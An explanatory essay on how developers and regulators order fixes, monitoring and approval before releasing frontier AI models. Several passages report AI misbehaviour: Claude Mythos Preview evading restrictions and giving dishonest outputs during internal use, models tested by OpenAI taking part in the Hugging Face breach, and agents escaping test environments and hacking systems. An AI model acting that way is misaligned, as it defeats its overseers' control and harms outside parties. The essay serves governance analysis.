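# The order of design changes, monitoring conditions and approval in releasing frontier AI models

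## The release decision and the steps to be ordered

A release decision settles whether the developer of an AI model makes it available, and to whom. The stakes are highest for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Such a model can find flaws in widely used software or help a biologist plan an experiment, and attackers can use the same abilities. Before the model is released, someone has to decide which faults the developer must fix first, which risks can be monitored once it is in use, and who can block the release.

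A design change is a change to the model or the system around it, made to lower a risk, such as retraining, adding a filter or removing training data. A monitoring condition is a requirement, attached to a release, to watch for stated signs of harm and act when they appear. A doctor sets a similar condition when prescribing a drug that requires monthly blood tests and stopping it if the patient's liver values rise. An approval is permission that must be given before the release may go ahead. Advice is a finding or recommendation that whoever decides on the release may reject. Mitigation is a broader term than design change and covers any measure that lowers a risk, including a limit on access or a security measure.

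### From the end of training to public access

Gemini 4 Argon, the flagship model Google released in the autumn of 2026, followed the usual path, which begins with capability tests. Developers run these on several snapshots, copies of the model saved during training, and some tests use a version without the safeguards that make a model decline harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes biology tests on such a "helpful-only" version. If the model refused, the tester would learn little about what a user could get out of it after breaking those safeguards.

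Developers compare the results with capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger mitigations. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, compares twelve companies' published policies and lists such thresholds in nine of them and conditions for halting a deployment in nine. Some thresholds also determine the order of steps. Under OpenAI's policy, a model with a "High" capability needs safeguards before deployment, while a model with a "Critical" capability needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. Citing Google's safety report, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that Google could not rule out that Argon, without mitigations, was approaching the company's thresholds for help with major cyberattacks and for dangerous biological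 information. Google treated that doubt as sufficient reason to add mitigations.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, sorts the available measures by where they act. A developer can take dangerous material out of the training data or train the model to refuse. It can also add a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, or limit who gets access. All of these measures can fail. A model can piece together the missing knowledge from harmless sources, and further training on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo the refusals. Developers rely more on measures that work while people use the model than on attempts to remove dangerous knowledge. Argon is typical in this respect. Google screens its use with classifiers, probes that read the model's internal activity, and monitors on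 its written reasoning. Such a classifier is still a design change, because the developer builds it and can test it before release, whereas a monitoring condition requires people to read the alarms and act on them.

Then the developer tests again with the mitigations on. Testers look for jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. According to the Forum, developers test each safeguard alone, to locate weak ones, and all of them together, which can expose failures among safeguards that work well in isolation. The risk that remains with the mitigations working is called the residual risk. Google reported that Argon's red-team results, the outcome of mock attacks by testers, "satisfied required launch thresholds". The phrase did not reassure Mowshowitz, with some reason, since an outsider who does not know the thresholds learns little from hearing that a model met them.

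The release decision may rest on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages. The developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator then decides whether to proceed. The developer bears the burden of proof because the system is assumed to be unsafe at the start. In the paper's illustrative case, the risk is unacceptable if the yearly probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that no safety case can rule out unknown risks, so relying on one may create a false sense of safety.

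Apart from any legal duties, companies divide the power to decide in different ways. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination on how a new model changes the company's risk analysis. Outside testers' findings inform the launch decision but do not settle it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to outsiders.

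Google used a staged release for Argon, which means giving a few users access first and widening it as evidence comes in. Trusted cybersecurity defenders and early testers got the model on September 30, and developers, businesses and paying subscribers got it on October 13, according to Gulf News' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon AI model for developers, businesses* (2026). At the start, Google promised to gather early testers' feedback "as we iterate on guardrails", as quoted in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes improved protections against misuse that arrived with the wider release. A developer that releases open weights cannot stage access this way, because anyone can download the model's parameters and the developer cannot then recall or monitor every copy.

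After launch, Google looks for signs of deliberate misuse and acts against the accounts responsible. The model and its safeguards also keep changing. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reports the separate safety tests OpenAI ran for an October update to two models already in use. With Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5, Anthropic relaxed one safeguard to let users do some searching for software vulnerabilities. An update can raise a risk as well as lower one, so the developer needs to run the tests again.

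### Four basic orders

Fixing, approving, releasing and monitoring can follow one another in four basic orders.

| Order | Who bears the risk in the meantime | What can still be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Fix, then approve | The developer's staff and systems, and outsiders if a model under test escapes its limits; future users bear the delay | Almost everything, since no outside user has the model |
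| Approve on condition of later monitoring | All users, and everyone whom misuse could hurt | Access to a model on the developer's own servers, but no harm done before the alarm |
| Release to a few, fix, then widen | The first users and the people their work affects | The early users' access, and the plan to widen |
| Release, then fix what is found | The public, with no agreement beforehand on what to watch for | Future access to a model on the developer's servers; with open weights, almost nothing |

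OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it lacked the time to meet its safety standards, so fixes had to come before approval. Fixing a model before approving it protects the public from the product, but not from everything that happens in the laboratory. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*, two models that OpenAI was testing took part in a security breach at the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI paused some development for two weeks.

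When a regulator approves a release with a monitoring condition, everyone is exposed to the model's risks from the first day, and the condition shortens that exposure but cannot prevent it. For example, the regulator might require the developer to report every serious jailbreak and disable the affected feature within a day.

A developer can release a model to a few users first to gather evidence it lacks. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 a limited preview in June 2026 partly to learn whether the safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their normal work, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6* (2026). But these early users may not use the same product as later ones. The Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* reports that Google gave its trusted defenders Argon without the cyber guardrails. Google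 could therefore learn little from their work about how well those guardrails would hold.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a company has released a model first and left the fixes for later. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as a "preview" before publishing its model card, a summary of the model's properties and tests. The governance expert Kevin Bankston told Fortune that the delay and the missing results suggested unfinished safety testing, but that Google might have finished the tests and held back the results until full release. The public record fitted both explanations, so outsiders could not tell from it whether Google had finished testing before the preview.

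### Evidence from use and harm beyond repair

The argument for early release is that some evidence does not exist until a model is in use. Claude Mythos Preview is an example. Anthropic released it to only a small number of partners in April 2026 because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Before giving its own staff access to an early version, Anthropic held a 24-hour review in which a team ran roughly a dozen sets of tests. The team replayed a week of internal coding requests, and security specialists tried to get the model to smuggle out its own weights (its learned parameters). The review found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. A few dozen significant incidents followed during internal use, and the review had caught none of the most concerning behaviors.

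Testing can miss such behavior partly because it is rare. Through monitoring, Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs. If a behavior appears independently in a fraction *p* of outputs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* outputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, and a 95% chance takes about 3/*p* outputs. At a rate of 0.01%, that is 30,000 outputs. Clearly dishonest behavior appeared in fewer than 0.0002% of outputs, so the same chance of seeing it would take at least 1.5 million. Testing more outputs would not have been enough on its own, because Anthropic had difficulty reproducing in its automated tests the long working sessions on networked computers in which the problems arose.

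Anthropic adjusted the training several times in response to the incidents and judges the final model greatly improved. Monitored use by staff had supplied evidence that the tests could not, while retraining was still easy. But gathering that evidence exposed Anthropic's own systems to risk, and the company concedes that it did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it first put them to work.

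Some harms cannot be undone, which is a reason against releasing a model early. A company can shut off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot undo a data theft or bring back people killed by a weapon. Anthropic urged outside users of Mythos Preview not to use it where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse. Releasing a model's weights openly is itself irreversible, and it makes a monitoring condition much less useful, since no one who detects a problem can shut the model off.

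### A fix promised and a fix installed

Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has the same underlying weights as the restricted Mythos 5, plus classifiers that block risky requests or pass them to an older model. At the launch, Anthropic recalled that it had said in April that it hoped to offer abilities of this level to all users once it had developed protections strong enough to prevent misuse reliably. By June the classifiers existed and testers could attack them. The UK's AI Security Institute attacked them, and Anthropic offered outsiders a bounty for finding weaknesses.

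Anthropic wrote that it had prioritized the robustness and coverage of the classifiers "in order to launch Fable more quickly", and that it would work on their precision after the launch. Imprecise classifiers block harmless requests along with dangerous ones, so this order somewhat inconvenienced legitimate users. If Anthropic had launched with precise classifiers that let some dangerous requests through, and promised to fix them later, the victims of misuse would have borne the harm.

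Once a fix is installed, its effect can be measured, for example by counting how many attacks get through. If the developer has only promised a fix, the evidence is about the developer's intentions, its record and perhaps its schedule. That may be a fair reason to trust the company, but it does not lower the residual risk on the day of release. In a single release, one fault may be fixed before approval and another left for afterwards, so the order has to be checked for each fault.

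### The date of "before deployment"

A demand for a fix "before deployment" is incomplete without a date. Buhl and colleagues define deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, which is broad enough to include use by a company's own employees. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from February 24, more than five weeks before any announced release. Thousands of Google employees were using Argon before the public could. Such internal use is normal, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) puts its usual length at weeks or months.

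The gap also matters for oversight. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that current rules blur the boundary between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment", so a system in daily use inside a company can fall outside the regulation entirely. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because there is no standard procedure for reporting on such models, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out. OpenAI reduces the ambiguity by treating research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on internal deployment.

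For Argon, "before deployment" could mean before the first employee used it, before September 30 or before October 13. The protections that Google improved alongside the wider release were in place before deployment only if deployment means October 13.

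## Who may stop a release under the rules in force

Whichever date counts as deployment, a demand to fix a model before then has force only if someone can hold back the release. As of December 2026, that person is usually an executive at the company that built the model. Under the published rules, no public body in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom has to approve a frontier model before its developer releases it. The European Commission can intervene after release, California can sue, and government institutes test models early with the developers' permission. China comes closest to requiring approval, but only for services open to the public.

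### Six tests for telling approval from advice

A body's name is a poor guide to its power, because companies and governments use the word "review" both for checks that can block a release and for checks that cannot. Six questions bring out the difference:

1. Can the body lawfully stop the release?
2. What happens if it stays silent past a deadline?
3. Must the developer answer its findings?
4. What does it cost the developer to ignore them?
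5. Has the body published its criteria?
6. Can the developer appeal?

Regulators that can stop a company from acting differ most clearly in what happens when they do nothing. In the United States, a drug company may not sell a new drug until the regulator approves it, however long that takes. Companies planning a large merger must notify the antitrust authorities and wait, usually for 30 days, but if the authorities do nothing in that time, the companies may close the deal without their consent.

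The third and fourth questions are about how much weight advice carries. A body without a veto still has influence if the developer must reply to it in writing or risks a lawsuit by ignoring it. If the criteria are published, outsiders can check whether a decision followed them. If a decision is appealed, the body has to give reasons that someone else can examine.

The table applies the questions to the main bodies as they stand in December 2026. For a company's internal bodies, "the developer" means the staff who want to release the model.

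| Body | Can it stop a release? | If it stays silent | Must the developer answer? | Cost of ignoring it | Published criteria? | Appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | No | The CEO may decide without it | No stated duty | None stated | Yes, in broad terms | Not needed; the CEO may overrule it |
| OpenAI's CEO | Yes | No release | Yes | Breach of company rules | Yes, in broad terms | The board may reverse the decision |
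| OpenAI's board | Yes, by reversing the CEO | The CEO's decision stands | Yes | The board can replace the CEO | None for reversals | None stated |
| Anthropic's CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes | No release | Yes | Breach of company policy | Yes, in broad terms | None stated |
| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Their consent is necessary only for some risk reports | Those reports lack approval; other decisions stand | Yes, for those reports | Breach of company policy | No separate ones | None stated |
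| Google DeepMind's governance bodies | Yes, once a model reaches a critical level | No release | Yes | Breach of company policy | In part | None stated |
| California, under SB 53 | No | The release goes ahead | It must publish reports and report incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | Largely the developer's own | State courts |
| New York, under the RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | No | The release goes ahead | As in California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Largely the developer's own | State courts |
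| European Commission, through its AI Office | Yes, normally after release | The release goes ahead | Yes | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes | EU courts |
| US agencies under Executive Order 14409 | No | The release goes ahead | No | None in the order | No; the benchmark is classified | None |
| CAISI (US) and the AI Security Institute (UK) | No | The release goes ahead | No | None in law | In part | Not needed |
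| Embedded assessors | No | The release goes ahead | No stated duty | Bad publicity | Scope of work only | Not needed |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes, for public services | The service stays closed | Yes | Suspension of the service | In part | None in the filing rules |

### Sign-off inside the companies

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the CEO, or someone the CEO designates, decides whether to release a model and accepts any residual risk. Before that decision, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads the reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or different conditions. The CEO may also act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair. The group's role is advisory, except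 that it decides whether a model falls under the framework when this is unclear.

OpenAI's board can stop a release. Its Safety and Security Committee may call for reports and review decisions, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. But the CEO does not have to wait for the board, so the board has to notice a bad decision and act in time to stop it.

The safety review that OpenAI requires before each move to wider use does not change this division of power. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so no particular determination is guaranteed a review.

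These rules are also changing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. The April 2025 version had anticipated an update before any model got that far. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Later in September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify that practice.

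Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in effect since July 8, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer together judge whether a risk assessment is adequate and decide on the deployment plans that depend on it. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that selects some of Anthropic's directors, learn of the decision afterwards.

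This order changes if Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because its models add little to the danger that competitors' models already pose, an argument known as marginal risk. Both the board and the trust must then explicitly approve the risk report. The extra approval is sensible here because an executive under competitive pressure would find this argument the most convenient one. But the approval applies to risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, not with each model. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not expressly require the board to approve that analysis.

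Outside reviewers have even less power. Anthropic must commission a review when a risk report covers models that can automate AI research and the report's redactions hide information important for judging the risk. The reviewers may publish their disagreements. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days but does not yet require those comments before the board and trust look at the report, so criticism can arrive after the executives have decided.

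Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as published in September 2025, requires a corporate governance body to find the safety case adequate before the release of any model that reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels. This counts as approval under the first two tests, but the framework describes the body only in general terms, so an outsider cannot easily tell who would have refused a release.

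Such vagueness is common. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found it unclear who holds the final decision or a veto. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, while Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The scores rate documents rather than conduct, so a careful company with a thin document would score badly. At least one company, Anthropic, has since rewritten its policy.

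A company can also change the rules its own officers apply. Five versions of Anthropic's policy took effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Each change needs the board's approval, after consultation with the trust, so the CEO cannot drop an inconvenient rule alone, but outsiders have no say in the changes.

### California and New York: publish, then release

State law gives these internal rules some backing by holding a developer to the document it has published. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 1, 2026. A large developer must first publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. By the time it deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played in them. After release, it must report a critical safety incident to the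 state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The state does not approve any step in this sequence, so a developer that publishes its report and opens access in the same minute has complied. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose evidence that government bodies can check. The paper describes the law as a first step that will produce evidence for later policy. The law is well designed for gathering evidence, but nobody can use it to keep a dangerous model off the market.

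California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. That is a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size, and the embarrassment would probably hurt more. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is also legally unclear what counts as a violation. Most of the frameworks they scored use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development. It is hard to catch a company breaking such a promise, so the fine gives developers some reason to write vaguely.

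California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has turned to older, more general laws. In November 2026 he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, alleging a public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). His office accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

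If Bonta wins, a court could set conditions on how OpenAI tests its models, which SB 53 does not allow any official to do. One of the two models in the breach had not been released, so the suit covers conduct before any release decision. OpenAI says the state has singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. A court order of this kind comes after an incident and a lawsuit, so it cannot serve as a routine check on the next model.

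New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it is not yet in force in December 2026. The bill the legislature first passed would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul dropped that prohibition and follows California's approach. It requires developers to publish frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The original wording would not have created a licensing office either, but it would have given courts a direct ground for finding a release unlawful.

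### The European Union: notification with later powers

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. The notice may therefore arrive well before release, but the provider doesn't have to wait for a set period or a reply before releasing the model.

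The Safety and Security chapter of the Act's Code of Practice sets out the order in more detail. Companies may sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory analyzes the risks, applies mitigations and then decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It promises not to put the model on the market if it decides that the risk is unacceptable. It explains its decision in a Safety and Security Model Report. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, should have this report by the time the model goes on the market. A signatory acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim one, so a model can be in public use for three weeks before the AI Office has the full report.

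OpenAI published its own version of this procedure, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further mitigations bring the risk down. OpenAI itself judges what is acceptable. It records in a report why the risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. If it has reasonable grounds to think the reasoning has been materially undermined, for example by a serious incident, it reassesses the risk and updates the report as appropriate. Otherwise it checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can skip the update if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, or if a more capable model is less than a month away. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes, but the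 framework gives it no explicit veto over a release.

Once a developer has decided to release a model, the European Commission can demand documents and conduct its own evaluation of the model under Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act. It can then require the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk that the evaluation has substantiated, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers have applied since August 2, 2026, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The provider may offer commitments in a "structured dialogue", and the Commission can make them binding. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses to comply, and the provider can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

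Under this system, developers notify the AI Office, which can intervene later but does not approve models in advance. If the Office reads a model report and does nothing, the model stays on the market. But the threat of a recall gives developers more reason to take the Office's questions seriously than those of any American or British testing body, and a sensible developer would settle a serious objection before launch.

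The Commission may soon use these powers formally for the first time. Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, according to Reuters, that the Commission plans to open investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's article *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*.

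The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. According to the same article, some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests in which the agents escaped. If they are right, the Commission can recall a finished product but has little power over a laboratory that is still building one. The period when design changes are easiest to make would then be unsupervised.

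### Federal testing without a veto

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for the cyber abilities of AI models. The Director of the National Security Agency uses the process to determine which models count as "covered frontier models".

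The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development belongs in the covered class. The developer can also give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to select those partners. The order sets no interval between the partners' access and public release.

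The order's thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that gave the government one afternoon would still be within its terms. The order attaches no consequence to an unfinished test or an unfavorable result. Outsiders cannot check a decision against the criteria because the benchmark is classified. Developers receive the assessments only "as appropriate", and they cannot use the order to challenge a finding in court because it creates no enforceable rights.

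Section 3 ends with a clause that bars reading it as authorization for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only what officials can do under section 3, and section 5 preserves the authority that agencies hold under other laws. The clause did not prevent the administration from requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists among the administration's other approaches.

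The same analysis identifies three ways voluntary review could miss a dangerous model: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. It also presents Congress with a choice between keeping the voluntary approach and requiring tests before release. Most leading American developers already give the government early access, which makes the first gap less pressing.

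The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, tests AI models under voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test models before public release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. It has no permanent legal standing, and developers can withdraw from the agreements. Executive Order 14409 did little to strengthen its position. The order gives the decision on covered models to the National Security Agency, and its section on frontier models gives CAISI's parent institute only a consulting role.

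The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, also tests models by agreement. It has found and reported weaknesses in several developers' safeguards, but no statute lets it hold back a release or requires a developer to reply.

### The White House Accord and the embedded assessors

The White House has since tried to strengthen checks inside the companies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

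- The company runs internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company remedies the problems it has identified.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company remedies the problems.

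The accord creates no new legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The board committee comes closest to being able to stop a release, since it is charged with ensuring remedies and might insist that a fault be fixed before launch. But Mascellino's account mentions no requirement that the remedy come first, so a company could release a model with a known fault, repair it later and still comply with the four layers.

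On December 3 the White House announced that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Until the standards are issued, the auditors will have to judge each company largely by its own rules.

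OpenAI presents its embedded assessors as part of the same effort. These are outside researchers who work within a laboratory and see material that outsiders normally do not. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR examines alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce looks for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire analyzes models during training. Apollo studies whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it.

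Apollo's terms show how much power such an assessor has. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms, under which a team of six works inside OpenAI for four months and publishes two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may also disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

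These protections serve Apollo well as an author but give it no say over a release, and a four-month engagement might not coincide with one. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, pledged to give evaluators.

Anthropic has gone further on access, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had received employee-like access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. It compared the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The comparison fits their access but not their power, because a bank examiner reports to an agency that can restrict the bank's business, whereas METR can only publish.

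### China's filing requirement

In China, providers of some public AI services effectively need permission to launch, although the rules call the process *bei'an*, which ordinarily means registration and not a license. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, providers of public services that could shape opinion or mobilize people must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, this includes general-purpose chatbots. Officials test the model during the process, and the provider does not open the service until it is registered, so an unanswered filing keeps it closed.

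The national standard behind the assessment mostly concerns unlawful or politically sensitive content. It requires, for example, that a model refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. A model could pass and still be dangerously good at hacking. The measures also exempt developers that do not offer a service to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a company's internal use of its own model.

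The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors include many Chinese companies and institutes, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed for readiness to govern frontier AI had relatively stable arrangements for mitigating risks, constraining a system's permissions and controlling its deployment.

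## Choosing between fixing first and approving with monitoring

The executive who decides on a release works from a list of faults that testers have confirmed or only suspect. Every model has faults, so a developer that waited to fix them all would never release anything. Developers therefore need a way to decide which faults justify a delay and which they can monitor after release.

### Five questions about each fault

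| Question | Answer that favors fixing first | Answer that favors release with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| How bad is one event? | People die, or a hospital loses its records | A user gets a useless reply |
| Can anyone undo it? | No, as with stolen data | Yes, with a refund or a correction |
| How soon would someone notice? | After months, or never | Within hours, through complaints or alarms |
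| How fast can a fix reach users? | Slowly, because it requires retraining or because users run their own copies | Overnight, on the developer's own servers |
| Would tests before release find the fault? | Yes, fairly reliably | No, it appears only in heavy real use |

A model can have some faults that should be fixed before release and others that can be monitored afterward. Suppose its classifier wrongly blocks some chemistry homework. Each block does little harm, students complain the same day, and the developer can loosen the filter overnight, so the developer can release the model and monitor complaints. Suppose a jailbreak also gets the model to write working attack code. Attackers have strong reasons to hide the jailbreak, and nobody can make stolen data secret again. Testers can attack the safeguards before launch, so the developer should fix this fault first.

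A fault that tests cannot find may still be dangerous. Delaying the release gains nothing in that case, and if the harm is repairable, monitoring is the better way to learn about the fault. If the harm is irreparable, neither delay nor monitoring protects anyone, so the developer has to limit the damage another way, for example by releasing the model to a few users first or by leaving out the feature.

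### The comparison as a formula

When the harm can be put in money, the developer can compare the two choices directly. Fixing first pays when

q × p × r × h × (Td + Tf) > b × D

The symbols stand for these quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the fault exists.
- *q* is the chance that work before release finds and removes it, if it exists.
- *r* is the number of harmful events a day while the fault is active.
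- *h* is the harm per event.
- *Td* is the number of days until someone detects the fault, and *Tf* the number of further days until a fix reaches users.
- *b* is the benefit of having the model in use for a day.
- *D* is the number of days by which fixing first delays the release.

If the developer releases at once, the fault does harm from the first day until the fix arrives, so the expected harm is p × r × h × (Td + Tf). Work before release prevents that harm only if it succeeds, so the left side also contains q. The right side is the benefit everyone loses during the delay.

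The table shows four cases with invented numbers. In each, p is 0.2, r is 0.1 events a day, h is $50 million, b is $0.5 million and D is 18 days, so the delay costs $9 million.

| Case | q | Td + Tf | Harm avoided by fixing first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow detection and repair | 0.8 | 18 days | $14.4 million | Fix first |
| Fast detection and repair | 0.8 | 3 days | $2.4 million | Monitor |
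| Weak tests before release | 0.4 | 18 days | $7.2 million | Monitor |
| Open weights | 0.8 | 365 days | $292 million | Fix first |

With q at 0.8, each day of exposure causes $0.8 million in avoidable harm, so the choice changes at a little over 11 days. Good monitoring can therefore justify an earlier release. But if the developer has only promised a three-day response, the 18-day figure is the right one to use.

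With an exposure of 18 days, the better choice changes at q = 0.5. A developer that can only estimate its tests' chance of catching the fault at between 40% and 60% cannot use this formula to choose, and should look for better evidence about its tests.

If the same 18 days would repair several faults, the cost of the delay should be counted only once. For example, two separate faults might each have q = 0.4 and $7.2 million of avoidable harm. Neither justifies a $9 million delay alone, but together they do. A developer that assesses each fault separately would therefore release too early.

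The formula also leaves out the cost of an interruption. Shutting off the model during a repair stops the harm sooner, but users lose its benefit until it returns. If the repair takes 15 days, fixing first saves a further $1.2 million (0.8 × 0.2 × 15 × $0.5 million).

Estimates of r and h go out of date quickly. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on a hardened simulated company network, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while the later GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards and had no human defenders on the network, so the result doesn't estimate real-world r. But anyone who reused GPT-5.6 Sol's figures for its successors would have badly underestimated the danger.

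### Open weights and Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer cannot recall open weights, so Tf has no natural end for them, and the 365 days in the table are an arbitrary horizon. In practice, the added harm shrinks as defenders repair their software and as attackers get equally capable models elsewhere.

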